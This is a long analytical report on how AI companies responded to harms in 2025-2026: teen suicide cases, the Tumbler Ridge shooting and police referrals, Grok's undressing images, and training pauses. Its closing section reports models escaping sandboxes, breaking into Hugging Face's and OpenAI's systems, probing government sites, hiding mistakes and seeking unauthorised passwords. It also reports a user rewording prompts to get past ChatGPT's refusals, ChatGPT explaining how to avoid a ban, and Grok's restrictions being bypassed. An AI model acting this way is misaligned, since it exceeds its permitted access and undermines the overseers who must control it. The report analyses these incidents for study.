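Reducing that number would mean restricting more adults. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 800 million of them adults. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of those adults (an invented figure), it would place 40 million of them in the teenage version alongside 88 million teenagers, so nearly a third of the people there would be adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who had been wrongly flagged and did not want to give up their privacy to fix it.

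Age prediction also lets OpenAI loosen its rules for adults while tightening them for teenagers. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax its restrictions and allow erotic conversations for adults, which it can defend only if it can keep children out. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder, and by March the company had postponed it indefinitely. Errors in predicting age matter more as the rules for teenagers and adults diverge.

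ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, combines most of these measures. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about eating disorders. The chatbot is not allowed to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings.

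The new limits on emotional dependence respond directly to the Raines' complaint, which describes at length how ChatGPT presented itself as the friend who understood Adam better than his own brother did. This version of the rules came sixteen months after his death. When Common Sense Media reviewed the launch, nobody outside OpenAI had tested how well the model follows them. When Engadget asked what kind of conversation about eating would trigger an alert to a parent, OpenAI said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could.

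### Are the answers safer?

There is more evidence about ChatGPT's answers than about its users. Before the changes, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable teenagers and judged more than half of 1,200 replies to be dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT usually gave a warning, then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

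In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. The estimate is rough because such conversations are so rare that false alarms are hard to avoid, as they are when detecting livestreamed attacks.

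The company also reported three kinds of improvement in conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI measured | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in everyday use that fell short of its guidelines | OpenAI's estimate | 65% fewer |
| Undesired answers in difficult conversations (a sample of 630) | Mental health experts | 52% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Answers that met its guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Software | 91%, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |

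These results agree fairly well. In the automated test, for example, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 61%. The improvement is probably real, although OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and published the results while defending itself in court.

However, OpenAI gave only the percentage change. It could also publish how often ChatGPT failed before, and without that rate readers can't tell how many bad answers remain. Suppose each of the 1.35 million people received one critical reply a week and 2% of those replies used to fall short (another invented figure). A 65% cut would reduce the number of bad replies from 27,000 a week to about 9,500.

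The experts who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. So although a score of 91% means that ChatGPT nearly always followed OpenAI's guidelines, clinicians could still disagree about whether many of those answers were good.

OpenAI's figures on long conversations are harder to interpret. In October 2025 it said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations had improved by a further 50%. If this means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, so the second test must have used much harder cases. Testing on harder cases is sensible, but the result would also mean that a year after Adam Raine's death, ChatGPT still often responded unsafely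 in some realistic long conversations.

Outside testers rate ChatGPT's safeguards less favourably than OpenAI does. Common Sense Media agreed that ChatGPT had become better at detecting a crisis but rated its risk for mental health support "unacceptable" and advised teenagers not to use it for that. OpenAI also has a form on which people in the European Union can report harmful replies. Researchers who used it in the name of a 13-year-old girl got no response to 19 of their 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

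None of this shows whether fewer people die. The Raines' lawyers say Altman "admitted" that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. That number appears to be an estimate from population figures rather than a count, since about 14,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and roughly a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT. With that many users, some will die by suicide whether ChatGPT helps, harms or makes no difference. Only a comparison with similar non-users could show its effect, and OpenAI seldom learns what happens to someone after a conversation ends.

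### When refusing is the wrong answer

The Raines asked the court to order age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation in which someone discusses methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI has introduced weaker versions of age verification and parental consent. It has not adopted the automatic cutoff, and still trains ChatGPT to refuse the dangerous part of a request and keep talking.

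OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and is immediately cut off may feel rejected and not tell anyone else. The *Model Spec* treats changing the subject as a violation, and criticises a reply that says "I am not a therapist" and gives a phone number. Adam Raine had told ChatGPT that the people he turned to had ignored him, so one more referral might not have helped him much. Lavis and Winter made a similar argument about Instagram's 2019 ban.

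But a sympathetic listener can also replace people who could intervene. ChatGPT could have kept talking to Adam without helping him hide his plans or answering his questions about methods, and its written rules already required it to refuse such help, so the argument against refusals is a poor defence of its replies in the excerpts. There seems to be no published study of whether people seek help elsewhere or give up after a chatbot refuses them, so OpenAI and its critics are both relying on clinical judgement.

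*Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (Belanger, 2025) reported the day after the controls launched that many adult users had a different complaint and wanted OpenAI to treat them "like adults". The company's software can move a sensitive conversation to a model the user did not choose, and a novelist writing about a suicide may look like someone in danger. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the new safety notes. This is mildly reassuring about everyday chats, but the users most likely to object are those who discuss difficult subjects for good reasons.

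### More lawsuits and a state law

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users or people around them, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). The total exaggerates how widespread the alleged harm is, because 37 of the suits came from victims of a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court has combined a number of the mental health cases into one proceeding. One judge's early rulings may therefore affect many families.

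By then California had also passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two years after Setzer's death. Britain took almost six years to pass its Online Safety Act after Molly Russell died. The California law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, but not those used only for tasks such as customer service. A company must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing material that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

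OpenAI and Character.AI had already announced most of these measures, so the law mainly stops them from dropping the measures later and requires competitors to adopt them. Its extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which could encourage companies not to find out. A company that predicts its users' ages, though, will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

From July 2027, companies must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention annual reports that include how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. This will give outsiders a regular figure for the first time, but like a platform's count of removals, it won't measure harm. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT made more than 100 such referrals to Adam Raine before he died, and they would all have added to the total.

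## What have AI companies changed after their products were linked to harm to others?

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting ChatGPT users to the police, a change it announced after a user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It made more than 200 reports in three months, but outsiders can't tell how many of the people reported would have hurt anyone. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to undress women and children in photographs. Journalists found that Grok would still make sexualised images of real people after xAI had announced a fix.

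In the suicide cases, the person at risk was the chatbot's user. The victims in Tumbler Ridge and the Grok scandal were other people, so parental controls and reminders to take a break could not have protected them.

### What OpenAI had seen

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. She wounded another 27 people, according to Dupré.

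In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it over discussions of gun violence but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company did not do so because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Canada's national police force confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

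After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, later reviewed large parts of her chat history, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his findings. She told ChatGPT she had been banned, and it explained what had triggered the ban and how to avoid another. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got past the refusals with small changes of wording. The two accounts also contained long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious.

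OpenAI has declined to tell Follman whether its software ever flagged the second account. If it didn't, reviewers never saw what she wrote there after June 2025, and a looser rule for calling the police would not have led them to report it.

### Who decided not to call the police

According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended going to the police, and that company leaders vetoed this. The suits say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes Lehane as a veteran political strategist.

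OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also denied that the people who make these decisions do not prioritise safety. Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to report the account.

Other sources support part of the families' account. The *Wall Street Journal* reported soon after the shooting that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police, and OpenAI itself says it considered doing so. Kwon's quoted denials concern Lehane's role and the company's motives, so it seems fairly well established that there was an internal disagreement. The only accounts of who settled it, and why, still come from the two sides, and they conflict.

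### The revised threshold

OpenAI's current standard for notifying the police uses nearly the same words as its original one. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) quoted the original standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

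OpenAI now needs less evidence to decide that a case meets the standard. A user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Software still flags conversations first, and trained staff then read them in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

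O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. That is easier to conclude now that the account's owner has killed eight people, because nobody who knows about the killings can read the conversations as a reviewer did in June 2025.

In her letter, written sixteen days after the shooting, she says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack. Global News asked the company exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before February, OpenAI had a chance to apply the stricter criteria to accounts it had already banned, including this one. The letter does not mention any such review.

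### Canada's response

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Geist reports that Solomon was disappointed not to hear of any "substantial new safety protocols" and that the justice minister threatened regulation unless the company changed. The Logic reported that the government had also reconvened a panel of experts on online harms.

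Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised in a letter that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, refer users to local helplines, get better at detecting returning users and periodically check how sensitive its violence-detecting software should be. Solomon said that Altman had agreed to "several actions" he had asked for, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. OpenAI mostly promised to expand its existing measures, as Facebook did after the Cleveland killing.

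British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She has also asked the federal government to amend the criminal law so that someone is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

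The claim about the phone call may be right, but it depends on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. They might have looked for guns in the house, or they might have talked to a teenager who had committed no obvious crime and then left.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published its first figure for referrals to law enforcement, reporting over 200 between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries the cases came from, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The total is about one referral for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Even the looser criteria evidently exclude nearly everyone who writes something violent.

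OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of a cyberstalking case in Florida and the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian arrest shows how hard it is to know whether a referral was right.

OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Brazilian man's ChatGPT messages about wanting to kill his son, and the FBI alerted Brazil, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which draws on reporting by the BBC's Brazilian service. The police believed he meant to kill the eight-year-old by 20 June, and arrested him on 19 June. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and an officer said that everything the platform had reported proved true. The man's lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The police and courts could hardly ignore such messages,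 but after 54 days in custody he went home with an electronic tag, and by September nobody had charged him.

He may have been days from killing a child. He may also have been a suicidal man who would never have touched his son. Because the police stepped in, nobody will find out, and the same is true of every referral that works. (The arrest also came before July, so this case can't be one of the 200.)

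His lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine whole conversations. They have a point, since a reply can draw out a violent fantasy or turn an idle remark into a plan. The replies might also embarrass OpenAI, which is a good reason not to let the company choose what to send.

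OpenAI announced other changes with the figure. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. Users OpenAI believes are under 18 will get less practical information about weapons, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Five weeks earlier, Follman had written that the Tumbler Ridge attacker's last exchanges with ChatGPT were partly about past shootings, so the limit on detail about past attacks looks like a response to his article. The weapons limit might not have applied to the attacker, because she was 18.

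The ability to end a chat is a departure for OpenAI, which has refused to automatically cut off people who discuss suicide methods. Ending a chat may be more appropriate when someone discusses violence against others, since a person who wants to hurt someone else is not always asking for help, though some are.

### Where to set the bar

When AI companies lower their threshold for reporting users to the police, they identify more people who would have attacked someone, but they also send officers to the homes of more people who wouldn't have. Real attackers are so rare that most reports will be false alarms, as with attempts to detect livestreamed shootings.

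A company deciding whether to lower its threshold for referrals should weigh how many more harmless people it would report for each extra attacker it catches, which is higher than the average across all its referrals. Suppose OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year, roughly its current rate, and 20 of them concern people who would otherwise have attacked (the 20 is invented, as are the figures for the lower threshold). It reports 39 harmless people for each attacker. Now suppose it lowers the threshold, makes 8,000 referrals and catches 30 attackers. The average rises to about 266, but catching the ten extra attackers means reporting 7,190 more harmless people, or 719 for each one.

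Whether 719 reports is too many depends mostly on what the police do with them. Many people would accept 719 short, polite conversations at the door to prevent a school shooting, but few would accept 719 people spending 54 days in jail. OpenAI controls the threshold for reporting but not how police respond, and it has users in countries whose police are far more dangerous than Canada's. Every weak report also takes up time that officers could have spent on a strong one.

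Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the account would have been better than only banning it. But he argues that a duty to report what people write in private would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He says the duty would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because the same logic would apply to the emails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies handle. He thinks the public should judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it followed them.

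A lower bar for contacting the police may also deter people from seeking help. The Brazilian farmer wrote in one message that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. Someone frightened by such thoughts might well tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, but would be less likely to do so if it could bring the police to their door. We don't know how many people this would deter, so it is a reason for caution about a much lower bar but a weak argument against any particular threshold.

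The families point out that OpenAI had already singled out this user. Its staff had read her conversations, so she had lost most of her privacy before anyone discussed the police, and the families say the people who knew the case best wanted to call them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, also rejects the comparison with a search engine because, he says, the chatbot was "helping plan murders". A company whose product has taken part in a conversation about killing has a stronger duty to act than one that only stores someone's email. This addresses much of Geist's worry about a rule that spreads to everything people write.

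*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson PC, asks whether OpenAI's policies took account of the risk of not reporting, or only of the risk of reporting too much. It's a fair question, because a company can follow its own procedures even though they may guard against only one kind of mistake. The lawsuits could create the opposite problem. If courts make companies pay when they fail to report an attacker, but not when they report someone harmless, companies will report almost anything to the police.

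A company can also warn someone other than the police. OpenAI already alerts some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and a relative can do things an officer can't, such as locking away a gun. In both Tumbler Ridge and the Brazilian case, though, the people in danger included the user's family, so a careless warning could increase the danger.

Geist and the families could probably agree on disclosure. He wants companies to publish the standards they use and yearly totals of their reports, and OpenAI has now published some of both. It has also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of users it bans. The most useful figure would be how many attackers OpenAI missed. When the police name an attacker, OpenAI can check whether that person had an account, whether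 its software flagged the account, and what its staff decided. It did this after Tumbler Ridge, and could do it for every such attack and publish the totals.

### Undressing people with Grok

Grok is built into X, where users can publicly ask it for something and it replies publicly. Around the start of 2026, many users began asking it to remove the clothes from photographs of real people. At the peak in early January, it did this thousands of times an hour, according to industry watchdogs cited in Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Some of the images showed children. Software for this had existed for years in more obscure parts of the internet, but Grok made it free and put the results on a large social network.

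xAI called the images of minors an "isolated" lapse. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers. This must have reduced the volume, since most users don't pay, and a subscriber is easier to trace than an anonymous account. But it left subscribers free to carry on, in effect turning the abuse into a paid feature. The separate Grok app also went on making images for people without a subscription, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day.

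After more criticism from governments, X announced a second set of restrictions on 14 January (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Its safety team said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. The next day, the Washington Times (2026) reported that, by several accounts, it had not yet done so. X also blocked such requests from users in some places, including Britain, where it cited a law against creating sexual deepfakes without consent. The British government claimed "vindication". Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its formal investigation open, according to TechSpot. The American government had done little by then.

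### Tests of the restrictions

On the day of the second announcement, Musk publicly asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation, and several people could. TechSpot reported that *The Verge*, testing in Britain with free accounts, could still undress pictures of real women through X's apps and websites.

In a more systematic test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok dozens of prompts after X announced the new limits. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) says the results suggested that the core pattern of abuse remained. Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the Grok images it examined. This is weaker evidence, because a nude image may not show a real person, or may show someone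 who consented.

These tests show that the restrictions sometimes failed, but not how often. Grok may still refuse most casual users even if a determined reporter can get around the restrictions, so the number of images on X of people digitally undressed could have fallen by nine-tenths after 9 January or hardly at all. xAI could show which by publishing how many requests for these images Grok receives each week and how many it fulfills.

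### The European ban

The European Union has since banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in pictures. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU added it to the AI Act, its main law on AI, through an amendment that took effect in July. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month.

Eleven months from scandal to enforceable ban is quick compared with the EU's regulation on terrorist content. But the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. Those duties are meant to prevent harms less visible than the one that prompted the ban.

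The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It is easy to enforce against an app that exists only to undress people, at least if authorities can reach its owner. Enforcement is harder against a general image tool like Grok, because it has many lawful uses and its maker can point to safeguards that work some of the time.

### A warning about a person and a warning about a feature

OpenAI's hesitation in June 2025 is much easier to defend than xAI's decision to keep selling subscribers a feature that could undress people in photographs, even though the consequences in Tumbler Ridge were far worse. Acting on OpenAI's warning meant predicting what one person would do, and a mistake in either direction could have ruined someone's life. xAI had nothing to predict, because the feature it was warned about was visibly hurting people thousands of times an hour. Switching it off would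 have barely affected innocent users, since hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

Features are also easier to legislate against than decisions about police referrals. The EU could name what it wanted to stop, but a law on referrals has to describe a degree of suspicion, and a company can apply the same wording strictly or loosely, as OpenAI has done.

Outsiders can also test a product feature. Reporters needed only an account and some photographs to find that Grok's restrictions did not always work. Testing OpenAI's referrals to the police in the same way would risk prompting a police visit. OpenAI could instead give outside experts a sample of old flagged conversations, including some by people who later attacked someone, without identifying which ones those were. It could then publish how many of the attackers and how many of the other users the experts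 would have reported.

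## What does the platform record predict for larger AI risks?

Platforms usually acted after a visible disaster, repaired the failure journalists had described, and neglected harms that built up slowly or out of sight. If AI companies behave the same way, they will get better at handling accidents they have already had and stay unprepared for a much larger one. The evidence from 2026 is a little more encouraging. After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped part of its training, which costs far more than rewriting a rule, and it stopped training again in September. But staff took much longer to end the incident that preceded the second pause than the rules from the first pause seem to have allowed.

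The suicide and shooting cases involved people talking to a chatbot, whereas in the 2026 incidents models did things nobody had asked for. Some researchers who fear an AI catastrophe hope that accidents like these will serve as warning shots, meaning incidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to act.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got out of their closed test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had worked together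 to score better on the test.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, for two weeks. It was also delaying its largest planned run and rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said the breach was not its only reason, because it had also found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Both reasons are believable. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source said the breach had started a broader shift in thinking at the labs.

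One of the August measures gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert from monitoring software was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The next serious incident came less than five weeks later. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Software flagged the incident within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the run ended only after two and a half hours, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. OpenAI detected the problem quickly but took about two hours longer to stop the run than its August procedure appears to permit. The company considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones.

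On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it announced the second pause, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

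The measures that followed went further than those of August. OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job, which stops its output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

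Removing internet access takes away the risky feature, as the most effective protections for teenagers did. The 35-second figure is less informative because it counts only from when somebody gives the order. In September most of the delay came after the alarm, and it is unclear whether staff were still deciding what to do or struggling to shut the job down. A faster off switch fixes only the second problem. The automatic stop could fix both, provided the software detects the breach.

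### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. It also wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it.

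The delay is a counterexample to the idea that companies act only after a scandal, but a weaker one than it first appears. Before the delay, Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Mills reports that the Hugging Face breach and later incidents led AI executives to make such calls. The summer's incidents may have made the delay easier to justify, even if no single incident caused it.

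Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Both can be right, because six weeks matters a lot to Anthropic's position, but its smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

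OpenAI had also acted on its own findings before the Hugging Face breach became public. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This is how learning from small accidents should work, though the only public account is OpenAI's own.

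### Would a warning shot lead to action?

People who expect a visible AI accident to prompt action think it can persuade those whom arguments have not. An oil spill ended years of deadlock in Congress, and an AI accident could similarly get existing proposals adopted. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) observed that high-profile incidents had already changed AI policy, for instance by provoking opposition to a discriminatory algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications.

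Events in 2026 support this view up to a point. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had paused twice and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. American legislators were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The United States and China had agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

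The sceptics also have a precedent. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, argued in 2022 that COVID-19 should have been the ideal warning shot for pandemics, yet governments had not even restricted the riskiest virus experiments. The United States restricted federal funding for such research in 2025, which weakens his argument slightly, but that was five years after the pandemic began.

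Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist, made a related argument in 2017, doubting that any event short of catastrophe would make it acceptable to panic about AI. He cited a 1968 experiment in which three-quarters of people who sat alone in a room filling with smoke reported it, but only a tenth did when two others, who were in on the experiment, ignored it. People judge danger partly by whether others look worried, so an alarming event may not alarm anyone who sees colleagues carrying on. Yudkowsky's claim now looks too strong, since the heads of two leading companies have publicly asked for a slowdown. But President Trump dismissed the idea of "putting on brakes" the day after OpenAI's second pause became public.

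A third possibility is that people act but do too little or choose the wrong target. Some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, according to Mills, and many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. They may well be right about individual cases. But AI executives told Mills that models get around restrictions in ways no human has thought of, so a company that blocks only the routes its models have already used will keep discovering new ones.

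Laws can be narrow in the same way. *Bridging the Gap* credits public concern with several measures, including a law on employers' use of AI in job interviews and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves. Neither would address a model that escapes a sandbox. Publicity can also draw attention to the wrong incidents, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests tools to flag cases that are viral but minor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that somebody who wanted to keep restrictions in place could even cause incidents on purpose.

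So far, 2026 fits the third possibility best. Companies have done a good deal to contain models in training, where the accidents happened. National law has changed much less, and states were still leading AI regulation in the United States at the end of November.

### How AI labs differ from platforms

AI labs have far more failures to learn from than platforms do. Livestreamed massacres are so rare that nobody can tell from a year's count whether a safeguard worked. According to Mills, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, most of which had caused no known harm outside the lab. Some were tests in which the companies had tried to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could pass only by escaping.

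A lab can also repeat the test after a fix, which Facebook could never do with the Christchurch attack. At a rate of 1.5%, 20,000 runs would produce about 300 escape attempts, and a fix that halved the rate would show up clearly. (The model might behave better only because it recognises the test, so the result would still need checking against real use.)

Frequent small failures do not reveal how likely a catastrophe is, however. Suppose each large training run carried a 5% chance of disaster, an invented figure that almost everyone would find unacceptable. The chance of completing 20 runs without one would be

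(1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.36,

so a company could easily have a clean record and conclude that its methods were safe. The real risk also changes with each more capable model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes a similar point about a world that has restricted the development of advanced AI: a lack of incidents there would be only weak evidence that lifting the limits was safe.

Outsiders see much less of what happens in an AI lab than of what happens on a platform. Anyone with an account could find copies of the Christchurch video on Facebook, but only the company can see how a model behaves in training, unless the model reaches someone else's computers. In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, including cases in which models hid mistakes and looked for passwords they had no permission to use. The earliest dated from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI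 discloses six new safety incidents*). Companies that respond mainly to publicity will therefore face little outside pressure to fix most of their failures, as Facebook did in Myanmar before 2018.

Mistakes may also be harder to reverse. A platform can restore a deleted post or close a forum it should have closed a year earlier, but it cannot undo the deaths that prompted the change. Once model weights are stolen, people can copy them endlessly, as with the Christchurch video. Platforms usually wait for a failure and then repair it, which works only if the first failure is survivable. Anthropic's decision to secure its weights before training makes more sense than anything it could do after a theft.

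Competition is also more intense between AI labs than it was between platforms. Facebook could hire more reviewers without risking the loss of its users to a rival, whereas a lab that pauses may lose a lead of a few months. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had earlier reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*.

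Amodei believes competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This effect is plausible for practices that take little money or effort, but a company would lose more from a long pause than it would gain from a few good recruits.

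Finally, the victims are different. Molly Russell's father and the parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine campaigned for years or went to court. The victims of the summer's incidents were mostly organisations, such as Hugging Face and government agencies, which can repair their systems and resume their work. A larger accident could hurt people everywhere, who would have had no reason to campaign beforehand. However, OpenAI's models also broke into OpenAI's own systems, so the company has a selfish reason to control them that Facebook lacked when hatred spread in Myanmar.

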